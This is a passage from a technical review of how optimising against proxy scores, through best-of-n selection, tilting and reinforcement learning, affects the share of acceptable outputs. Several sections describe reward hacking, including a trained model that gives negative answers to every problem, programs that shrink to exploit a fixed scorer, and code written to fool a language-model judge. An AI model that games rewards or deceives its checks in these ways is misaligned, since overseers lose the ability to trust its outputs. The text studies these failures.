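| 64 | 0% | 2.7% | 97.3% |

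The third draw lowers the chance of too few items by 9 percentage points and raises the chance of too many by 5. The fourth lowers the chance of too few by only 3 points and raises the chance of too many by another 5, so the share of acceptable outputs peaks at three draws. From 11 draws onwards, the share is below its starting value.

Exponential tilting does worse, with an acceptable share of at most about 67%. Tilting at strength β is equivalent to including each of the ten items independently with probability p = e^β/(1 + e^β). The acceptable share is therefore the probability that a binomial count with ten trials is five, six or seven. Setting its derivative to zero gives 126(1 − p)³ = 36p³, so the share peaks at p ≈ 0.60.

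When each method's share of acceptable loads peaks, the average load is about six items (6.3 for best-of-3 and 6.0 for tilting). Tilting shifts the whole distribution upwards but barely changes its standard deviation, which goes from 1.58 items to 1.55. The acceptable range covers only three sizes, so 16% of tilted loads are too small and 17% are too large. Best-of-3 reduces the standard deviation to 1.18, because it returns a small load only if all three draws are small. Even best-of-2 produces a larger share of acceptable loads than tilting does at its peak, with a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats compared with 0.21.

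A cruder score would be safer than either. If the system drew until it got a load of five or more items, the share of acceptable loads would be 582/638, or 91%. The share changes most sharply in a search that starts with an empty van and adds one item per step. It is 0% before step five, 100% from step five to step seven, and 0% after that.

### Ordinal optimisation

Engineers often have to choose among more designs than they can simulate accurately. In 1992, Yu-Chi Ho and colleagues proposed ordinal optimisation, which ranks the designs with a crude model, keeps several of the highest-ranked and estimates how many of them are good. A good design is usually one in the top few percent under an accurate model. The method is called ordinal because it relies on the order of the designs rather than their exact values.

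Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, calculate the "alignment probability", which is the chance that a selection contains at least k good designs. Suppose that g of N designs are good and someone picks s of them blindly. The probability is hypergeometric:

P(at least k good) = Σ C(g, i) · C(N − g, s − i) / C(N, s), summed from i = k to the smaller of g and s.

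Each term is the fraction of all possible selections of s designs that contain exactly i good ones. With 1,000 designs, 67 blind picks have a 99% chance of including at least one of the best 67.

The acceptable share can be low even when the alignment probability is high. Those 67 picks contain 4.5 good designs on average, so a design drawn at random from them is good only 6.7% of the time, the same as without selection. Ordinal optimisation works despite this because the engineer then evaluates the selected designs accurately. A system that submits one of them unchecked has only a 6.7% chance of submitting a good design.

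Selecting with a useful proxy raises both the number and the share of good designs. *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals*, a chapter of a 2007 textbook by Ho, Zhao and Jia, demonstrates this with 200 designs whose true costs run from 1 to 200 in steps of 1. A crude model estimates each cost by adding a random error between 0 and 100. About five of the 12 designs with the lowest estimates are among the 12 with the lowest true costs, compared with an average of 0.7 for a blind selection of 12. The share of good designs rises from 6% to about 43%.

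A proxy also allows a shorter list. A blind selection needs 57 designs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 50 out of 1,000. With a proxy, 19 are enough if its random errors cover the same range as the true values, and 29 if they cover five times that range, according to a formula that Lau and Ho fitted to simulations. These figures are conservative and apply to designs whose true values are fairly evenly spread.

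Lau and Ho call blind picking a lower bound, arguing that any relevant information improves the selection. They assume the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every design. A missing constraint breaks this assumption because it causes errors only in the designs that violate it. In the van example, the 56 highest-scoring subsets are exactly the 56 that exceed the limit, so picking 56 by score gives no acceptable loads, while picking 56 blindly would give about 32.

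*Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* proposes treating a complicated model's errors as noise, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a pattern. This may be reasonable for errors too intricate to describe briefly, but it doesn't justify treating a forgotten capacity limit as noise, because one line of code describes that limit completely.

### When a missing constraint matters

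Under unlimited optimisation pressure, the acceptable share depends only on the highest-scoring outputs, so omitting a constraint from the proxy reward does not lower that share if those outputs happen to satisfy the constraint.

In *BOOST*, Chehade and Karaki (2025) choose battery and solar-panel sizes for a small electricity network that also has a diesel generator. Their crude model omits the generator's minimum output, which the accurate model enforces whenever the generator is on. The omission barely changed the ranking of all 100 combinations of sizes (rank correlation 1.000). The two models' costs were also close, so the minimum output probably adds little to the cost of any design.

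In the two-stage procedure, the crude model ranks 90 of the 100 designs, and the accurate model then re-evaluates the best 18. The procedure found the best design in 82 seconds, whereas evaluating every design with the accurate model took 170 seconds. The second stage also applies the constraint that the crude model omits, before the final design is chosen. However, the electricity data were synthetic, and a different omission from the crude model could have changed its ranking.

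Another remedy is to screen out designs that probably violate a constraint. *Constrained ordinal optimization* (2006) does this with an imperfect feasibility model before picking blindly, and finds that it takes fewer picks than blind picking alone. In the van example, suppose a filter catches 50 of the 56 overloaded subsets and rejects nothing else. The acceptable share under best-of-64 rises from 2.7% to 67%, but with 1,000 draws it is only 0.2%, because six overloaded subsets remain at the top of the ranking.

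Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, study a task with almost the same structure. An access policy allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. A language model must identify which features explain the decision, so there are again 1,024 possible subsets. One proxy rewards "sufficiency", meaning that the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so citing all ten always earns the maximum reward.

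The true reward also falls when the model cites irrelevant features. It is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the fraction of cited features that matter and R is the fraction of a minimal explanation that the model cites. Small penalties apply for long answers and for misstating the decision. If three features explain the decision and the model cites those three plus five others, P is 3/8 and R is 1. The true reward is 0.55, while the sufficiency score is perfect.

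Over 150 training steps on the sufficiency score, the proxy reached 0.940 and average true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model cited an average of 7.5 features at the end of one run and 8.6 at the end of the other. Training on the true reward instead raised average true reward to 0.871. In ten repeat runs under varied conditions, sufficiency training always ended with a lower true reward than training on the true reward did, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The repeats show that the proxy is a worse training target than the true reward, but not that optimising it is worse than no training. The results are averages, so they don't give the share of explanations that cite only relevant features.

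Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a score computed from a policy with one rule missing. They checked all 124,416 possible situations and found that dropping the most important rule changed 10.1% of the allow-or-block decisions. Yet in comparisons between pairs of explanations, this score ranked the worse one higher only 4.2% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the sufficiency score. The rate of wrong decisions was therefore a poor guide to how well the score ranked explanations.

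### Near misses and repeated attempts

Some scores reward outputs for nearly satisfying the constraints. *SailSearch* (2026) describes an AI agent working on Market Split problems, in which the goal is to find a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies several equations exactly. The agent could search with many different bases, which are alternative ways of representing the problem. Under an early rule, it put more effort into bases whose candidates had come closest to satisfying the equations. It ran more than five million checks on one basis without finding a solution, then switched to dividing its effort more evenly among the bases. Only exact solutions are acceptable, so the share of acceptable outputs on that basis remained at zero.

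When the score is an exact check of the constraints, extra attempts help, though often by less than the average success rate suggests. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026) compares language-model systems on seven combinatorial problems. With one sample, one of these systems, LLMCoSolver, satisfied the constraints 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the problem. With eight samples, it reached only 94% on the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two connected. If every sample had an independent 80% chance of success on every graph, all eight would fail fewer than three times in a million, so LLMCoSolver presumably fails almost every time on some graphs. FALCON, the paper's own system, repairs invalid solutions and satisfied the constraints every time with a single sample.

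The acceptable share also depends on whether any valid solution will do or only a near-optimal one. On *ConstraintBench* (2026), 65% of solutions from GPT-5.2-pro satisfied all the constraints, the highest rate among the models tested, and those valid solutions averaged 95% of the best objective value. But no model produced a valid solution within 0.1% of the reference solver's result on more than 30.5% of the tasks. The 95% average is therefore little help in estimating the acceptable share if the intent is a near-optimal solution.

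Stronger optimisation can also keep improving outputs when the proxy is learned. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) tilts a distribution of biological sequences towards high predicted fitness. Average true fitness rose as the tilting strength increased from 1 to 7, and exceeded the unoptimised average at every strength. The model's confidence sets also widened, so its predictions became less certain for the sequences that stronger tilting favoured.

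### Hypotheses checked against complete tables

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports a measure much closer to the acceptable share. In this pre-registered study, language models propose claims about two benchmarks whose results are already in tables. NAS-Bench-201 covers small neural networks in which each of six connections uses one of five operations. HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of training settings for another kind of network.

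A typical claim is that changing one connection helps less when another connection is absent. On NAS-Bench-201, a claim counts as true if the difference has the stated direction on all three image datasets and is at least two percentage points on each. The claim format allows 1,740 claims, of which 198 (11.4%) are true. HPOBench has its own threshold, and 41 of its 296 claims (13.9%) are true. Yang and Shi define precision as the share of a run's distinct claims that are true, so precision is the acceptable share with repeated claims removed.

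Yang and Shi used an AI optimiser to revise the instructions and sequence of calls given to a model. The proxy reward was another model's rating of the claims' novelty and quality. After three rounds of three candidates, they tested the resulting procedure in 24 new runs for each model and benchmark.

| Model | NAS-Bench-201: before | NAS-Bench-201: after | HPOBench: before | HPOBench: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
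| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 89% | 35% |

The judge's scores rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points, on a scale from 2 to 20, in the five cases where Yang and Shi compared them. Precision fell by 46% to 68% relative to the models' own unoptimised claims, which are the relevant base distribution. The optimised models were still right more than twice as often as someone picking claims at random from the full list.

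The judge's quality rating rose with the number of true claims, but its novelty rating was higher for claims that other models rated unlikely. The optimised procedure banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most often true. On HPOBench, precision also fell for the kind of claim that was still allowed, from 80–96% to 35–43%, so the ban doesn't account for the whole decline. All these results come from one optimised procedure, and they show precision only before and after optimisation.

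Optimising for a different score, which included the exact check, gave a better result. This score counted claims that were true and that other models doubted. One of the two optimiser runs produced a procedure that drafts 30 claims and keeps ten. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201, precision was 83% with the procedure, compared with 79% and 74% in two batches without it.

The rule for choosing the ten claims may not explain the gain in precision. When Yang and Shi kept the procedure but told the model to choose the claims most likely to be true, precision was 82%. Sonnet's separately stated beliefs barely distinguished true claims from false ones among the 30 drafts, so selecting by them would do little to raise the share of true claims, however many drafts there were.

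The selection rule did improve "excess truth", the number of true claims minus the number that a panel of other models would expect. Excess truth rose by 1.77 per run compared with asking for ten claims directly. But it can rise while the share of acceptable claims falls. For GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201, optimising for the judge raised excess truth by 1.04 while precision fell from 69% to 26%. Excess truth rose despite the lower precision partly because the panel also doubted many of the false claims.

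More experimental evidence had mixed effects on precision. When GPT-6 Astra designed 100 small experiments and read the results before proposing claims, its precision rose from 89% to 94% on HPOBench but fell from 69% to 50% on NAS-Bench-201, where Sonnet's also fell, from 79% to 45%. Each NAS-Bench-201 experiment changed a single network, so its result may not hold for other networks. Sonnet often followed these results even when they contradicted its earlier beliefs.

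### Billiards shots and partial credit

In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) test what happens as a search gets a larger budget. A language model turns a goal such as "knock the green ball into the red ball and pot the red ball" into a short reward program. Simulated annealing, a random search that gradually stops accepting worse candidates, then looks for the shot with the highest reward in a billiards simulator. Memery and Subr wrote separate code to check whether each chosen shot achieved the goal, so the success rate is the share of chosen shots that passed this check.

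The experiment used ten goals, 100 table layouts and budgets from 50 to 1,000 samples. A comparison run used the same search with a reward of 1 for achieving the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward programs led to a higher success rate at every budget. If the yes-or-no reward matches the checking code, its success rate should only improve with a larger budget, so the reward programs' success rate, which stayed higher, can't have collapsed by 1,000 samples.

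The advantage probably comes from partial credit. A yes-or-no reward scores all failed shots the same, so the search has no guidance until a shot succeeds. The reward program averages its conditions, so a near miss can score higher than a bad shot. If the conditions match the goal exactly, only successful shots get the maximum score, and partial credit affects only how the failures are ranked.

Extra conditions could favour the wrong shot in one of Memery and Subr's example programs, where the goal is to pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion. The program scores shots on five conditions, which also require the cue ball to curve around the black ball, hit the 9-ball after that curve, and finish near a chosen spot. A straight shot that pots the 9-ball cleanly meets at most three conditions and scores up to 0.6. A curved shot that meets every condition except potting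 the ball scores 0.8. If the search found both shots but none that met all five conditions, it would choose the curved shot, which misses the pocket.

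## Language models: keeping the best-scored of many samples

Best-of-n requires no further training of the language model. The model answers the same question n times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. A judge, which may be another language model or a trained verifier, supplies the proxy score. The experimenter then checks the highest-scoring answer against something the judge never saw, such as hidden tests for a program or the known answer to a sum. Nobody can list every possible text, but if this check is exact, the fraction of problems whose highest-scoring answer is correct estimates the acceptable share.

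### Verifiers for mathematics

An early experiment of this kind found a rise followed by a fall. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier to predict the label. A 6-billion-parameter model that used a verifier to choose among 100 solutions per test problem slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

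The fraction of problems solved by the smaller model rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually does more harm than good because it finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Suppose one solution in 1,000 to some problem is wrong but gets a near-perfect score. A batch of 100 contains such a solution about 10% of the time, and a batch of 3,200 about 96% of the time.

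Their remedy was to let several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200. A wrong solution that the verifier scores highly then wins only if enough other voters reach the same answer. The method resembles a quantiliser because it ignores differences in score within the top 1% to 5% of solutions.

The solve rate measures only whether the final answer is correct, and some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning. If an acceptable solution must also have sound reasoning, the acceptable share is lower than the solve rate.

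Later work finds similar problems when the verifier guides the search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tests beam search, in which a verifier scores partial solutions and the model continues only the best ones. On GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, beam search beat repeated independent sampling when each method produced few complete solutions, but did worse when each produced many. The disadvantage was larger on harder problems and on difficulty levels left out of training. These results only compare beam search with repeated sampling, so beam search may still have solved more problems as its budget grew.

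Best-of-n submits a correct answer only when the best-scored correct answer scores higher than the best-scored wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, to work out when accuracy keeps rising as n grows and when reward hacking sets in, and it reports datasets where each happens.

Verifiers that only pass or fail an answer produce a different pattern. Let α be the fraction of attempts that are correct, ε the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and ρ the fraction of all attempts that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the fraction of passing answers that are wrong as

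(1 − α) · ε / ρ.

If the first pass comes at the Nth attempt, the observed pass rate is 1/N. With ε at 1%, a passing answer is wrong about 9% of the time if one attempt in ten passes, and about half the time if one in 50 does. Human experts rechecked samples of passing answers and found more errors on problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges found fewer of these errors. As in the earlier two-task example, errors are more common on these problems because the problems are harder, not because the answers to any one problem get worse.

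### Language models as judges of code

Reddy and Karmakar tested language models as judges on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems that come with tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 to 48 programs for each problem. Haiku was also the weak judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strong judge. Both judges scored programs without running them, and the test results were used as the gold reward.

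Selection can't affect the result if all the programs for a problem earn the same gold reward, so Reddy and Karmakar excluded such problems. This removed 50% of the MBPP problems and 89% of the HumanEval problems, leaving 60 and 18. For the rest, they measured Snd@N, the gold reward of the judge's selections relative to that of selections made with the tests themselves. Between N = 2 and N = 32, the weak judge's Snd@N fell from 0.835 to 0.729 on MBPP and from 0.889 to 0.750 on HumanEval. The strong judge's Snd@N fell from 0.855 to 0.821, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

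As in the earlier experiments, a falling Snd@N doesn't necessarily mean that the selected programs got worse. On MBPP, the weak judge's average gold reward rose if the average from selecting with the tests increased by more than about 15%, and fell otherwise. If every program had the same chance of passing all its tests, and a gold reward of zero unless it did, the weak judge's selections would have improved for chances below about 64% and got worse for higher ones.

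The ratio gives an upper limit on the acceptable share because gold reward can't exceed 1. At N = 32, at most 72.9% of the weak judge's selections on the 60 MBPP problems were fully correct. If every program for the excluded problems was correct, Snd@32 across all problems would rise to about 0.86 on MBPP and 0.97 on HumanEval.

A separate test measured the share directly on 40 MBPP problems, and the weak judge's first choice was fully correct on 34 of them (85%). The candidates' average gold reward was 0.81, so at most 81% of them were fully correct before selection. With 40 problems, the standard error is about six percentage points, so the apparent gain is uncertain.

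The judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.12 with gold reward, yet Snd@32 was about 0.74. Reddy and Karmakar's Gaussian model would predict 0.12, because in it a judge with correlation ρ achieves a fraction ρ of what an exact check achieves. But their model measures gold reward relative to the average candidate, so a random choice earns zero, whereas a random choice among real programs earns their average gold reward, which may already be most of the maximum. The judge also gave many programs the same few high scores, which lowers the correlation more than it harms the choice of a winner.

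When Reddy and Karmakar combined rank correlation with the actual distribution of gold rewards, their median error in predicting Snd@32 across 21 problems was 0.04, compared with 0.79 when they used the ordinary correlation.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so a judge can become better calibrated without choosing better answers. Reddy and Karmakar fitted a correction that preserves the order of the scores. It reduced the average scoring error by 30% but couldn't improve the selections. For the most overrated programs, it increased the average gap between score and gold reward from 0.52 to 0.76. The judge had scored most programs too low, so the correction raised scores generally, including those that were already too high.

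Showing the judge a record of its past errors made its scores less accurate. A trained correction that also used features of the code more than halved the error, but it didn't raise the gold reward of the selected programs, probably because so many of them were already fully correct.

Simpler verifiers did far worse when judging unfamiliar problems. Reddy and Karmakar trained two such verifiers on human-written solutions to about half of the MBPP problems and tested them on the rest. With 256 candidates, Snd@N was 0.016 for a verifier that used surface features of the code and 0.052 for a stronger one built from decision trees.

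### Programs that look deceptive

Ordinary mistakes can fool a judge even when there is no intent to deceive. From the 32 ordinary samples for each problem, Reddy and Karmakar picked the program whose score from the weak judge most exceeded its gold reward, and the average excess was 0.53. They also instructed a model to write subtly wrong code, and the judge scored those programs 0.21 below their gold reward on average. They conclude that selection is a greater danger than persuasion.

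The comparison is weaker than it looks from those two numbers. Reddy and Karmakar used the gold rewards to find the most overrated programs, but best-of-n picks the highest-scoring program, which may be a different one that is correct. They also compared the largest of 32 errors with an average. The judge's scores were about 0.20 too low on average, and if its errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.35, the largest of 32 would average about +0.53 by chance alone.

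The test of deliberate deception also failed. The programs meant to be subtly wrong had an average gold reward of 0.84, about the same as ordinary samples, so most of them were right. Reddy and Karmakar acknowledge that this makes the test invalid. In another test, a model revised its program four times and saw the judge's score after each revision. The average score fell from 0.679 to 0.567, and gold reward fell from 0.878 to 0.733. A model better at deception might have succeeded in either test.

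The largest excess isn't a good measure of how badly a judge selects, either. It was higher for the strong judge (0.63) than for the weak one, even though the strong judge's selections earned more gold reward relative to the exact check. But the samples show that a model with no instruction to deceive can write programs that a judge rates far too highly. If best-of-n submits one of these programs, its high score isn't evidence that the model intended to deceive the judge.

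### When one draw decides the curve

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports a case in which a single program accounts for the harm from selection. GLM-4.7 wrote programs to find motifs, short DNA patterns where particular proteins bind. The proxy was each program's score on 15 datasets. A held-out benchmark of 53 proteins measured how reliably the motifs distinguished bound DNA sequences from random ones. The benchmark result is an average score, so it doesn't show what share of outputs were acceptable.

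Smith collected two pools of programs, all of which a language model had written in a single attempt. The prompt for one pool made the model follow the steps of the scientific method, and the prompt for the other left those steps out. For each N, he ran 5,000 simulations in which he drew N programs from a pool and kept the one with the highest proxy score. As N grew, the benchmark score of the selected program fell in the scientific-method pool, but rose and then levelled off in the other.

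The first pool contained 114 programs, and the one with the highest proxy score did badly on the benchmark. As N grows, selection returns that program more often, so the curve must approach its benchmark score. A set of 15 draws includes it only about 13% of the time. Another 114 programs from the same prompt might include several like it or none, so the difference between the pools is weak evidence about the prompts. Smith's result shows that selection can do harm without repeated revision, but not how often this happens.

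Selection by proxy score also missed the best program. The single-attempt program with the highest benchmark score (0.876) had a proxy score of 0.80, below the maximum of 0.87.

Programs that the model revised over many rounds reached higher proxy scores than any single attempt. In one run, the proxy score eventually reached 1.02, while the benchmark score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. However, seven of the ten revision procedures that Smith tested did not beat the expected best proxy score of 15 independent attempts from the second prompt. The most elaborate procedure did worse than those 15 attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens.

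*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports how often robots complete their tasks, a measure closer to the acceptable share. It studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, with a verifier choosing among N candidate actions. In one group of tasks, where the verifier's predictions exaggerated the response to each action, safe completion fell from 82% of trials at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. In another task, noise in the verifier's output caused completion to fall from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75.

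The researchers chose these examples because they showed more reward hacking than the rest, so they aren't typical. With a perfect verifier, safe completion across all 60 cases rose from 43.8% to 49.8% as N increased. With a flawed verifier, safe completion on some obstacle-avoidance tasks fell between N = 30 and N = 50, then partly recovered by N = 75. The share can change direction twice like this when η reverses more than once, but the recovery could also be due to chance.

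### Adding another check

A natural response to an unreliable judge is to require answers to pass a second one. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) studies when this helps. The task is autoformalisation, which means translating an informal argument into a formal language so that a program called a prover can check it. The prover can confirm that the formal argument is valid, but not that it means the same as the original.

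Xu, Quan and Freitas use repeated revision rather than best-of-n. A language model writes a draft, several checks report any faults, and the model revises it. The system returns the first version that passes every check, or its best version so far if the budget runs out. They define the pass-but-wrong rate, w, as the fraction of all problems for which the system returns an output that passes every check but is wrong. If c is the fraction of all problems for which it returns a correct output that passes, the acceptable share among passing outputs is c/(c + w).

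Suppose an added check misses a fraction m of the wrong outputs that used to pass and rejects a fraction f of the correct ones. For a fixed sequence of candidate outputs, Xu and colleagues prove that the new pass-but-wrong rate lies between

m · w and w + c · f.

The lower bound holds because the system still returns every wrong output that the new check misses. The rate of wrong outputs can rise only when the new check rejects a correct output, because the system then continues and may accept a wrong one later.

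Inside those limits, the result depends on what the system finds after a rejection. Let g be the chance that it later returns a wrong passing output after rejecting a wrong one, and h the same chance after rejecting a correct one. The new rate is

m · w + (1 − m) · w · g + c · f · h,

so the added check lowers the rate when c · f · h is less than (1 − m) · w · (1 − g).

The same check can help a poor system and harm a good one. Suppose it misses half of the wrong outputs and rejects a fifth of the correct ones, with g at 30% and h at 20%. For a system that previously returned correct passing outputs on 60% of problems and wrong ones on 30%, the check lowers the pass-but-wrong rate from 30% to 22%. For a system that previously returned correct ones on 95% and wrong ones on 2%, it raises the rate from 2% to about 5%, because there are few wrong outputs to catch and many correct ones to reject.

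Xu and colleagues tested the effect of individual checks by removing them one at a time from a set of eight. The table gives results for ProofNet, a set of university mathematics problems, and e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences with explanations. Each percentage is a share of all problems, and "passing" means passing the remaining checks.

| Check removed | ProofNet: correct and passing | ProofNet: wrong but passing | e-SNLI: correct and passing | e-SNLI: wrong but passing |
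|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 9.0% | 39.6% | 10.7% |
| Each statement matches its source | 72.9% | 15.2% | 56.7% | 28.0% |
| The conclusion follows | 58.4% | 30.4% | 51.3% | 13.0% |
| Types are consistent | 59.0% | 28.4% | 40.0% | 10.3% |

On ProofNet, the check that each statement matches its source removes many wrong outputs and almost no correct ones. On e-SNLI, it raises the share of passing outputs that are acceptable from 67% to 79%, but far fewer correct outputs pass.

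Checking whether the conclusion follows raises the acceptable share of passing outputs from 66% to 89% on ProofNet but leaves it at about 80% on e-SNLI. On ProofNet, most of the faults the check finds are errors reported by the prover, which correct outputs never have. On e-SNLI, a language model makes every decision for this check and rejects many correct first drafts. The check lowers the rate of outputs that pass but are wrong by 2.3 percentage points there, but it also lowers the rate of outputs that pass and are correct by 11.7 points.

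None of these removals clearly lowered the pass-but-wrong rate, so the experiments don't convincingly show that adding a check can raise it. The experiments also don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because removing a check changes the feedback the model receives and therefore what it writes next.

The measured rates depend on another language model's judgment of whether each output kept its original meaning. Compared with human annotation on ProofNet, that model missed 72% of unfaithful outputs and wrongly faulted 3% of faithful ones. If those error rates applied to the outputs that passed every check, the true rate of outputs that passed but were wrong would be about 27% on ProofNet instead of 9%.

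Rejecting a correct draft can also lead the model to damage it. Human annotators found that 24% of the e-SNLI problems they examined began with a correct draft that some check rejected. Revision corrected the output on 16% of the problems and spoiled a correct one on 8%. In one e-SNLI case, the model responded to a criticism of the reasoning by adding a premise that was not in the original, and the check on individual statements did not detect it. In two cases from the mathematics datasets, judges flagged a harmful change, but the system kept it because its rules prioritised progress with the prover.

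A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Xu and colleagues also used a judge to check that every claim in the source appeared in the formal version. This judge missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the statement judge had missed. If the two judges' errors were independent, it would have missed these outputs at the same rate as other unfaithful outputs.

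## Language models: training against a fixed reward

Best-of-n chooses among outputs from a fixed model, while training changes the model's weights, so each batch of outputs comes from a slightly different distribution. The difference matters most for rare exploits. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so an exploit that appears once in a million outputs makes up at most 0.1% of results at n = 1,000. Training has no such limit. If each step multiplied the odds of that exploit by 1.1, the exploit would make up half of all outputs after about 145 steps and 99% after about 193.

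A model learns only from the outputs it produces during training, so it may never learn a very rare exploit. But an update that favours one output also makes similar outputs more likely. Training can therefore reach an exploit through a series of more common outputs, each scoring a little higher than the last.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* describes a case in which training made a rare behaviour universal. The training method was GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and is trained to make those that score above the group's average more likely. Half the reward was for answering a mathematics problem correctly and half was for giving a negative number as the final answer. The untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave negative answers 0.5% of the time, so best-of-8 would have returned one at most 4% of the time. After training, all its answers were negative, although only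 about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. Pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct) fell from 7.6% to 4.1%, whereas training on correctness alone raised it to 63.4%.

### Gold reward and distance from the starting model

The best-known curves for this kind of training come from a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs written by a language model, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each fixed proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the average score from the gold model.

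They measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Relative to its starting value, the average gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted coefficients that depend on the method and the proxy, and β is not the tilting strength. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

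If score and true value are jointly Gaussian, tilting raises the average true value in proportion to d. The αd term in the best-of-n formula can be read as this gain, and the βd² term as a loss proportional to the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Neither formula can hold at every distance, because both eventually fall without limit, while the average gold score over a finite set of outputs can't be lower than the worst output's score. The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there.

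Proxies with more parameters or more training data generally led to higher gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

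The gold score peaked and declined much further from the starting model under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, was roughly proportional to training time. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike.

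These curves show the average gold score, which can rise while the acceptable share falls, as in the earlier example of half-right outputs.

The gold model is also an imperfect measure of what people want. The proxies have the same basic architecture and were trained on its labels, so they may share some of its errors. The experiment would count outputs that exploit a shared error as improvements.

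### A fixed scorer and real tests

Running programs removes the need for a second reward model. Reddy and Karmakar did this in a 2026 preprint, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on the Python problems in MBPP. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and training lasted 400 steps with a small KL penalty. The proxy was a linear scorer that predicted test results from the code's surface features and structure. They fitted it to the test results of 1,600 programs that the model wrote before GRPO training.

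The preprint compared four training runs, each with a different source of reward. The first kept this scorer fixed. The second and third refitted it every 25 steps on 10% of the latest programs, using real test results as labels in one run and a language model's estimates of those results in the other. The fourth used real test results as the reward. All four runs logged the test results of every program, and the final figures below are averages over the last 25 steps.

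| Source of reward | Final proxy reward | Highest executed reward | Final executed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scorer | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Scorer refitted on a language model's estimates | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Scorer refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

With the fixed scorer, the proxy reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615, while executed reward fell by 90% from its peak. The programs shrank to about 17 tokens, compared with about 44 in the run where the scorer was refitted on test results. A fully correct program earns an executed reward of 1, so at most 6.3% of programs were fully correct at the end.

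The 90% figure somewhat overstates the effect of the proxy, because executed reward also fell by a third from its peak in the run that used real test results. Each peak is the highest of many noisy averages, so some decline from it is likely even if the reward has no flaw. Comparing final values avoids this problem, and the run trained against the fixed scorer still ended with an executed reward 86% lower than that of the run rewarded by real tests.

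Refitting the scorer on test results kept most of the reward, and training executed about a tenth as many programs as in the fourth run. Refitting on the language model's estimates helped less, probably because they were often wrong. The scorer's average error on newly labelled programs didn't indicate when hacking was worst. Across 15 refits, this error had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the gap between proxy and executed reward.

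These results come from one training run per reward source. Reddy and Karmakar also chose a weak scorer to make over-optimisation visible with a small model. The size of the fall is therefore little evidence of what would happen with a stronger reward model.

### Fast programs and empty programs

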